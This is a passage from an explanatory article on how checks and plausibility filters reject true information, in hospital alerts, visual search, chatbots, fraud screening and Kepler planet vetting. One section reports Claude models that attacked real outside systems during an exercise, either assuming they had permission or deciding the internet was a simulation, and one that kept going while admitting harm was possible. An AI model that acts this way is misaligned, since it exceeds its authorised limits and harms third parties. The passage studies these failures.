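| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

After interaction alerts were reduced, clinicians accepted a larger share of them, but this may only be because the remaining ones were more serious. They responded no better to the unchanged duplicate-drug alerts and slightly worse to the unchanged allergy alerts. Even before the reduction, they had accepted allergy alerts about ten times as often as interaction alerts. These findings are evidence against a simple version of alert fatigue, though one order in six still triggered an alert, and habits may take longer than five months to change.

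The change also reduced the number of accepted interaction alerts by 223, while the number shown fell by about 14,800, so one accepted alert was lost for every 66 removed. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much harm the lost alerts would have prevented and how much the removed alerts burdened clinicians. Knight and colleagues counted cancelled orders, not injuries, and couldn't tell whether a clinician had cancelled an order and then placed it again. They also note that an overridden alert may still prompt a doctor to monitor the patient more closely.

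Choosing alerts for a particular setting may work better than removing a whole severity level. In a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, the software warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, after adjustment for other differences.

### Reminders, warnings and hard stops

Some hospitals use more forceful alerts for more dangerous prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146).

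These percentages measure how hard an alert is to get past, not how often it was right. Downgrading an alert to a reminder is almost the same as turning it off. The hospital had downgraded the alerts on prescriptions for a condition the drug isn't meant to treat, so nearly all of those prescriptions went through, including any that were dangerous.

A mandatory alert causes harm when it blocks an order that the doctor was right to place. One trial tested an alert, nearly impossible to override, that warned doctors not to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but some patients need both drugs. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the alert changed prescribing as intended. It also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and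 led some doctors to stop warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early. An alert that was easy to override would have let these patients have their treatment, but more of the other patients would have received the dangerous combination.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients are more likely to die the longer treatment is delayed. Many hospitals now use software, some of it based on machine learning, to detect sepsis early.

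*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in an independent test. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. Clinicians who learn to distrust such a system are responding sensibly to its record, but they may then dismiss its correct alerts too.

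Clinicians evaluated about 90% of the alerts from a sepsis-detection system called TREWS, compared with the usual 6% to 45% for medical alerts, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it had identified before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours. The study wasn't randomised, so part of the difference could come from how ill the patients were or how busy the staff were, although the researchers tried to adjust for this.

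Randomised studies provide better evidence that some alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which software flagged possible sepsis and also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which patients were 19% less likely to die where sepsis alerts were used, but warns that the alerts' accuracy varied widely.

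Alerts probably work better when they lead directly to something a person can do. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) found that medical AI systems brought real benefits when their output was tied to a specific, simple action. Sepsis predictions that several people had to interpret and pass on gave more variable results. By this account, the pharmacist in the 598-patient study may have mattered as much as the prediction.

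The standard response to a correct alert can be wrong for a particular patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who was helping in an emergency department when the system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. Sepsis treatment often includes a large amount of intravenous fluid. Hart resisted giving it because the woman was on dialysis and her body might not have been able to remove the extra fluid. Even if the alert correctly identified sepsis, the usual treatment could have been wrong for her.

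### Rare things are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are trying hard to find it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

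Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, later tested experts at work. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The session was also an obvious test, which may have made the radiologists more careful, so prevalence might not explain the whole difference.

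The gap was even larger among players of an airport security game, who found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. But in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither radiologists nor novices did worse with rare targets when they searched medical images for lesions.

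### Sensible caution or avoidable error?

Some of the prevalence effect is rational under Bayes' rule. A faint shadow is less likely to be cancer if one patient in a hundred has cancer than if half do. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence before saying yes would produce both effects.

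Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and wrongly reports a target in 7% of the empty images. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in both kinds of image, a rough calculation shows that a searcher trying to make as few mistakes as possible should miss 23% of targets when 10% of images contain one, and 53% when 1% do. Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% and 30%, so their reluctance to report a target increased less than it would have if they had been minimizing mistakes.

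But the calculation treats a missed target and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong when the target is cancer or a bomb. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy at a prevalence of 1% would be the same as at 50% with equally bad errors, and the searcher should still miss only 7% of targets. Knowing that cancer is rare should make a radiologist less confident that a shadow is cancer, but that doesn't mean the radiologist should send the patient home without another test.

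People respond to the stakes, though perhaps not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for finding rare targets improved performance, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

Bayes' rule also doesn't justify a failure to look. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at. Searchers look at fewer objects and give up sooner when targets are rare. Giving up early saves time and could be reasonable when the search doesn't matter much, but it isn't a judgment about the evidence, because the searcher hasn't seen the evidence. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found another avoidable cause of misses in the laboratory. Some volunteers had got so used to answering "no" that they pressed the button too quickly,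 and they corrected themselves when given the chance.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one increased the number of rare targets found. It gave searchers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they had at least partly made people more willing to say a target was present.

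*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) instead spread known targets through the search and told people after each one whether they had found it. This reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the rare one. Planting only common-looking tumours might therefore do little to help radiologists find unusual ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases caught no more cancers than the simpler precaution of having a second person read every image.

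## Do AI models reject true information that contradicts what they know?

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which promises users real-time content from the web, also denied the capture. Perplexity added that sensational claims of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

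### Training cutoffs and unused search tools

A chatbot's language model learns from text written up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff in September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. Foreign armies very rarely capture presidents, so a low prior probability for such a capture was reasonable.

But the lack of any capture in the training text wasn't evidence against one. Text from 2024 can't contain a report of a raid in 2026, whether or not the raid happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability shouldn't have changed. The question should have raised the probability a little, because people are more likely to ask about the capture of a president just after it happens.

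ChatGPT could also have searched the web. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably didn't retrain the model in two days, so the researchers think the problem was how ChatGPT decides when to search.

Chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. Automated systems determine from the wording and context whether a search is needed, and the companies don't disclose exactly how. If the system wrongly classifies a question as one the model can already answer, the model's outdated knowledge both produces the wrong answer and prevents the search that would have corrected it. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a different explanation, telling *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. In that case, a mistaken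 plausibility check on the question made a wrong answer more likely.

A search takes a few seconds and, like a bank's message to a customer about a doubtful payment, is an easy way to check. It would make sense for chatbots to search whenever the answer could have changed since their cutoff, even if they are confident. If a chatbot hasn't searched, it could at least give the date its information ends. Perplexity did mention that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but only after telling the user that the question's premise was unsupported.

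### How often chatbots get the day's news wrong

The Maduro case doesn't show how common this kind of error is. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on same-day news from 9 to 22 February 2026, with web search available. They used an AI model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC News reports in six languages, and collected 12,600 answers. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, GPT-5 got 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%. On the questions about the US and Canada, switching off web search cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

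Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In about 71% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had relied on a different source with different details. In 123 cases (8.2% of the errors and about 1% of all answers), it had found evidence but overridden it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. These overrides accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% for the other chatbots.

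Some of these overrides may have been factually correct. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, but the usual official figure of 4,096 km supports a different answer. The researchers graded answers against the article, so a chatbot that gave the more precise figure was marked wrong.

It can be hard for users to tell whether a chatbot has rejected a fact or failed to find it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot answered 10% because it had found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, not because it had considered the BBC's figure and rejected it. The user would have got the same wrong answer either way, but better search would fix the error only if the chatbot had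 failed to find the right figure.

The rate is probably higher than one in a hundred for news like Maduro's capture. Most of the questions were about details that the chatbots had no particular reason to doubt, such as the city where peace talks took place.

### When a document contradicts the model

Researchers can remove the effect of search by giving a model a document directly. If the document contradicts what the model learned in training, they call this a knowledge conflict. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models that were leading at the time, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Their procedure was as follows:

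1. Ask the model the question without any document, to find out what it already believes.
2. Ask again with a document that contains the correct answer.
3. Ask again with altered versions of the document. For a drug dose, the altered figure ranged from a tenth of the true one to ten times as much. For a name such as Bob Green, it might be Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the comical Blob Lawnface.

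The first column of results below covers cases where the model had been right and the document was wrong, and the other two columns cover the reverse.

| Model | Adopted the wrong document | Kept its own wrong answer | Gave a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% | 7% |
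| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% | 6% |

These models were much more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one. The often-quoted result of "over 60%" applies only to the two GPT models.

The models did resist some false documents. They adopted a document's answer less often when it was further from their own answer and when they were more confident in their own. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, its chance of adopting the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

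The models were therefore applying a kind of plausibility check, which probably affects true documents too. If a model accepts or rejects a document based on how much it differs from the answer the model would have given on its own, it will treat a very surprising truth much like a very surprising falsehood. ClashEval doesn't measure this directly, because Wu and colleagues varied how strange the false answers were but not how surprising the true ones were. The 4–7% in the table is an average over mostly unremarkable truths.

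### The cost of making models more sceptical

Wu and colleagues also tried to make three of the models less likely to accept false information from a document. They compared each model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for models generally being more confident when they have one, and used the answer with the higher adjusted confidence.

| Model | Adopted a wrong document, before and after | Kept a wrong answer against a correct document, before and after |
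|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% |
| Llama 3 | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% |

(Wu and colleagues calculated these rates over a wider set of cases, so they are about half as large as those in the previous table.)

GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it rejected correct documents four times as often as before, and Llama 3 rejected them nine times as often. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong, and ClashEval was designed to contain far more wrong documents than a normal search would return.

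If true and false contradictions were equally common, the correction would prevent about 20 of GPT-4o's errors for every six it caused. It would cause as many errors as it prevented if true contradictions were about three times as common as false ones. For news, the ratio could easily be higher than that. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document, so when a news article contradicts the model, the model is usually wrong. GPT-4o was also less confident about news than about most other subjects, which would limit the errors the correction caused.

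Adding four related documents had a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o adopted wrong answers less often, 38% of the time instead of 58%, but Claude Opus used the correct answer only 78% of the time, down from 90% with a single document.

### Telling a model to believe the document

A simple remedy would be to tell the model to rely on the document and ignore its prior knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how well this works in *Task Matters*. They first found questions that a model consistently answered the same way, then showed it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model's answer was that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

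The instruction only partly worked. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its prior knowledge. The contradiction hardly mattered when models only had to copy out a sentence, so they could find the information. They had trouble reasoning from information that contradicted their prior knowledge.

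The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, also failed. GPT-5.2 scored 89% when the passage matched its knowledge, 72% when the passage was absurd and 34% when the passage plausibly contradicted that knowledge.

A person who asks for a summary of a strange report usually wants to know what is in the report, whether or not it is true. If the model changes the strange part without saying so, the reader can't judge it. It would be much better for the model to summarise the report accurately and add that it seems doubtful.

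### Flagging a contradiction

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined how often models give this kind of warning. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had an AI model write convincing documents supporting a wrong answer.

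In one example, a man with a stab wound to the chest needs fluid drained from around his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. A user asks the model to help update an emergency department's protocol with this document.

The five models also rated how plausible each false document was, on a scale from 0 to 3. They flagged the contradiction almost every time for the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter of the time for the most plausible ones. This is a poor pattern for a safety check, because readers are most likely to need help with plausible errors. The ratings reflect these models' own judgments of plausibility, and a doctor might disagree with them.

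In a separate multiple-choice test, Gemini and two models with publicly available weights mentioned the contradiction considerably more often in their written reasoning than in their answers to the user. A user who doesn't see the reasoning would miss some of these warnings.

Luo and colleagues also tested documents written to support the correct answer. The models occasionally flagged these too, though much less often, and sometimes declined to use them. Some of those flags may have been justified, since the AI model that wrote the documents could have introduced mistakes.

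Flagging a true document does little harm if the model still does what the user asked, but refusing to use it is more serious. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the false claim. GPT-5.4's approach seems better when the model might be wrong, as long as the model makes clear which parts it has changed.

### Tests that contain only false surprises

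The results for correct documents don't show how models treat true information that contradicts what they know. Luo and colleagues chose questions that the models could already answer, so the correct documents agreed with what the models knew. They also didn't rate the plausibility of those documents. All the contradictions in the test were false, so a model that objected to every contradiction would have had a perfect detection rate.

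The audit of news chatbots included a test with the same limitation. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real events, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises and GPT-5 detected 36%.

Only the altered questions included the option "Insufficient information to answer", not the normal ones, so the test couldn't measure how often a chatbot would have chosen it when the premise was true. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when it rejected a true premise about Maduro. Training a chatbot to do better only on false premises could raise its score and also make it more likely to deny real events.

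A fairer test would mix true and false claims that are equally implausible to the model. ClashEval comes closest of these studies because it includes true documents that contradict the model, but it doesn't ensure that they are as implausible as the false ones.

### Overreacting to a surprise

Models can also give a surprising observation too much weight. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and a language model the results of imaginary sports contests and asked them to judge the athletes. Some athletes with a strong record lost once to a weaker opponent. The people's judgments were close to those of a program that applied Bayes' rule, but the language model sometimes dropped or reversed its judgment of who was faster after a single defeat.

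Suppose Ana races another runner, and the faster of the two wins 80% of their races. If each is equally likely to be the faster one at first and Ana then wins five races in a row, the odds that she is faster are 1,024 to 1. One defeat cuts these odds to 256 to 1, so she is still almost certainly faster. A model that now rates the two as equally likely to be faster has in effect discarded the evidence from the first five races.

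Wong and colleagues describe this finding as tentative. It rests on reading answers from one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is now old. But it fits with ClashEval, where models of the same period often abandoned a correct answer because of one document. In both studies, the models gave too much weight to the latest evidence. Making a model generally more or less sceptical wouldn't solve this, because it still wouldn't weigh the evidence against the prior.

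### Models that mistook the real internet for a simulation

AI models increasingly gather evidence themselves by running programs and visiting websites. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents it had found by searching its records. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

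Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, wrongly concluded that the internet they had reached was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook the systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the model had seen, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest.

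The research model took the question more seriously and ran tests. They produced mixed evidence, including a genuine security certificate and some replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. The model interpreted 31% of this evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy of the model. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet.

### A strong prior or a convenient conclusion?

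Both models had good reasons for a strong prior. Their instructions ruled out internet access, and Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one when they are unsure. That assumption was usually correct in training, but the models carried it into a situation where it was false, much as HadISD's software checked the heat of 2021 against the weather of earlier decades.

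A large amount of realistic evidence is also weaker than it seems. A good simulation would imitate every feature of the internet at once, so a hundred realistic web pages may not be a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and one simulation in a hundred is good enough to look real throughout. If everything looks real, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Only evidence that a simulation could not fake would lower them further.

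The gap between 79% and 1% is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks. The fresh copies hadn't seen the earlier part of the exercise, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. Some gap would have appeared even if Mythos 5 had reasoned perfectly.

However, a strong prior should affect the final conclusion without changing which hypothesis each piece of evidence supports. A genuine certificate is more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, so it is evidence against a simulation even if a simulation remains more probable overall. Mythos 5 instead tended to treat realistic details as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. No observation can count against a simulation if realistic and unrealistic details both count in favour of it.

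Anthropic's further experiments on Mythos 5 are also hard to explain by a prior alone:

- Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm in 13% of its answers to a follow-up question. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the answer as private, although the evidence hadn't changed.
- When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time. It stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% without seeing anything new.
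- At one decision point, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases.

The last result is the most telling, because if Mythos 5 had gone ahead on the belief that nobody would get hurt, doubt about that belief should have made it more cautious. The belief still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

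The research model's behavior seems to have depended more on what it believed. When the researchers replaced its mixed evidence with unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked those targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. When they changed the instructions to let it give up without a penalty if the exercise was broken, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. This suggests that the model would not have gone on to attack anyone if it could have stopped without a penalty, but it doesn't prove that pressure to finish had distorted its reading of the evidence.

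So both explanations are probably partly right, with the task having more influence in Mythos 5's case. Anthropic didn't find that Mythos 5 had deliberately misread the evidence, and its examination of the model's internal activity gave only weak hints of unspoken doubts. A cleaner test would show a model the same evidence in two tasks, one that it could finish only if the internet were simulated and another only if it were real. A model relying on a prior would reach the same conclusion in both tasks, while a model influenced by the task would tend to reach whichever conclusion let it finish.

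Even if the prior explained all of Mythos 5's beliefs, it wouldn't justify what the model did. By the formula for refusing payments, if attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop once the chance that the company is real exceeds about 1%. Mythos 5 put that chance at 5% and continued.

Anthropic's later training experiments also point towards the task as a cause of the biased reasoning. Anthropic had left some early training exercises out of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. When it trained another version with a wider range of such exercises, the median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Learning to accept failure doesn't teach a model how to recognise a simulation, but it does reduce the model's incentive to conclude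 that it is in one.

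## How can the cost of rejected truths be measured?

Anthropic could study those four incidents only because it had found them. The harm done by a plausibility check is similarly hard to measure, because rejecting an observation hides whether it was true. When a bank refuses a payment, no cardholder will ever dispute it as fraud, so an honest payment and a fraudulent one look the same in the bank's records.

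The problem of selective labels arises when people learn the truth only about cases that a check let through. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. When an officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when an officer refused a loan that the software would have approved. The company could therefore see what it would gain or lose by being stricter, but not by being more lenient.

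### How a check can reinforce its own mistakes

Selective labels also affect the next version of a check. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a fraud model at the payments company Stripe. It did well in testing, so the company began blocking payments that scored above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a second model the same way on newer data, and it did much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so their outcomes were missing from the second model's data. Manapat thinks the drop was too large to be explained by criminals adapting.

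*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses an artificial example to show how far this can go. In a loan version of that example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are type A and one in ten is type B, and the lender's model is so simple that raising one type's score lowers the other's. If the model starts by scoring type B slightly higher, the lender lends only to type B. Those applicants all repay, so retraining on their loans makes type B's advantage as large as the model allows. The lender keeps refusing 90% of its good applicants, and every loan it makes seems to confirm the policy. With repayment data on everyone, a single round of retraining would have removed type B's advantage.

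### Verification bias

In medicine, the definitive test for a disease is often a biopsy or another unpleasant procedure, so doctors mostly give it to people whose first test was positive. When the first test is negative, doctors effectively reject the possibility of disease and rarely check whether they were right. The resulting error is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

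*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had biopsies. Those biopsies found 5 cancers, which suggests about 50 among all 400. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

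The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. If doctors chose people with worrying symptoms for biopsy, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is too high.

The corrected figure also depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, it would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100% because it had found no missed cases, though one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

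### Releasing a random sample

The most direct way to count false rejections is to let some blocked cases through. Suppose a bank's software blocks 10,000 payments in a month.

1. The software marks the payments it would block.
2. A random number generator picks 100 of them, and the bank lets these through.
3. The bank waits for cardholders to notice and dispute any frauds. Manapat allows about 60 days.
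4. The bank counts the honest payments and scales up the result.

If 30 of the 100 prove honest, the estimate is that 30% of all the blocked payments, or 3,000, were honest. The 95% range for that share is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

or roughly 2,100 to 3,900 payments. Releasing four times as many would halve the width of the range.

The range accounts only for chance variation in which payments are drawn. If staff choose which payments to release, they will probably pick the ones that look honest, and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if some cardholders never notice a fraud, because the bank will count those payments as honest.

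The estimate also goes out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless we assume a limit on how fast it changes. The outcomes of the latest payments haven't arrived yet, so the bank's data would look the same whether those payments were all honest or all fraudulent. It therefore makes sense to keep releasing a few payments and to report how old the evidence is.

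Random release costs money. If each fraud costs $200, the 70 frauds in the sample cost $14,000. Manapat suggests treating this as a budget, and spending most of it on payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain. A bank can release riskier payments less often and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as it knows each payment's chance of release and none of them has a chance of zero. It gives each released payment a weight of 1 divided by that chance. For example:

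| Blocked payments | Chance of release | Released | Honest | Weight of each | Estimated honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 just above the threshold | 2% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 5,000 with high scores | 0.2% | 10 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

The estimate is again 3,000, but the bank has let through only nine high-scoring frauds. Releasing 1% of everything would have let through about 45. However, the second row depends on a single honest payment. The estimate would have been 2,500 if there had been none and 3,500 if there had been two.

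This method is least precise for surprising truths, here the honest payments that look most like fraud, because those payments have the highest scores. A bank that wants to know about them has to spend more of its budget on high-scoring payments than Manapat recommends.

The same weights can correct the training data. A released payment that had a 5% chance of release counts 20 times in training, once for itself and 19 times for similar payments that the bank blocked.

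Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn the truth only about the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest fraud scores, and found that such an insurer may never learn the true pattern of fraud. An insurer that chose claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be picked, seemed to learn it.

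### Planting known truths

In an injection test, the tester runs cases known to be true through a check and counts how many it rejects. Nobody has to let a fraud through, and the tester can create as many rare cases as necessary.

Astronomers did this on a large scale with NASA's Kepler telescope, which watched about 200,000 stars for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of one. Starspots, pairs of stars and instrument faults can produce similar signals. The final search found 32,534 signals, and a program called the Robovetter decided which to keep as candidate planets. Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, describe how they tested it:

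1. They added the dimming from an imaginary planet to the recorded images of each of 146,294 stars.
2. They ran the normal search on the altered images and gave the Robovetter the simulated planets it detected.
3. They calculated the share of these that the Robovetter kept, which they call its completeness. It was 85.2%.
4. To create false alarms, they turned the brightness records upside down, so that dips became bumps, and separately rearranged the years, so that a real planet's dips no longer came at regular intervals.
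5. They ran the search on this data too. The Robovetter correctly rejected 99.6% of the 28,735 false alarms.

The last figure makes it possible to estimate reliability, the share of accepted candidates that aren't just noise. If E is the share of false alarms that the Robovetter rejects,

reliability = 1 − (signals rejected ÷ signals accepted) × (1 − E) ÷ E

| Signals | Completeness | Reliability |
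|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 97% |
| Orbits under 100 days | over 85% | over 98% |
| Faint signals, orbits of 200–500 days, stars roughly like the Sun | 76.7% | about 50% |

The last row matters most to anyone looking for another Earth. The Robovetter rejected 98.9% of the false alarms in this group, yet about half of the candidates it accepted were noise. By the formula, it must have rejected about 45 signals for each one it accepted, so the 1.1% of false alarms that got through were enough to make up about half of the accepted candidates.

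Earlier Kepler catalogues gave doubtful signals the benefit of the doubt. For this one, Thompson and colleagues deliberately gave up some real planets to remove more noise. They also tried a stricter threshold for faint signals with long orbits, which raised reliability to 85% but lowered completeness to little more than half. Their estimate of the number of real planets hardly changed, because they could correct for both kinds of error:

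real planets = candidates × reliability ÷ completeness

With 100 candidates, a reliability of 50% and a completeness of 76.7%, about 50 candidates are real and the check has rejected about 15 other real planets. Nobody knows which signals those 15 are, but a scientist can estimate how common such planets are without identifying them.

An injection test can also show which part of a check rejects the most true signals. According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), the Robovetter's tests for signals that don't look like a planet at all removed about 12% of the injected planets. Its tests for pairs of stars removed 1.3%, and its test for duplicate signals removed 0.05%.

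Thompson and colleagues also compared the Robovetter's decisions with a list of confirmed planets. It had rejected 44 of 2,279, or 2%, compared with 15% in the injection test. Many of the injected planets had long orbits and faint signals, whereas astronomers have probably confirmed mostly the easier ones. Testing a check on well-known true cases can therefore make it look better than it is.

Some of the 44 may not be planets, but most of the rejections were clearly mistakes. Kepler-10b orbits its star in less than a day, and software meant to remove regular changes in starlight distorted its signal. Kepler-62f, a small planet that may be at the right distance from its star for liquid water, crossed the star only four times during the mission. The Robovetter discarded two crossings as doubtful, which left fewer than the three it required.

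Injection tests measure losses only for the kinds of signal that researchers inject. Planets that orbit a pair of stars cross them at irregular times, so Kepler's search wasn't suited to finding them. The catalogue contains none of the confirmed ones, and the 85.2% figure doesn't reflect this gap. Simulated false alarms also have to be realistic. For faint signals with long orbits around all types of star, estimated reliability was 24% using the upside-down data and 51% using the rearranged data.

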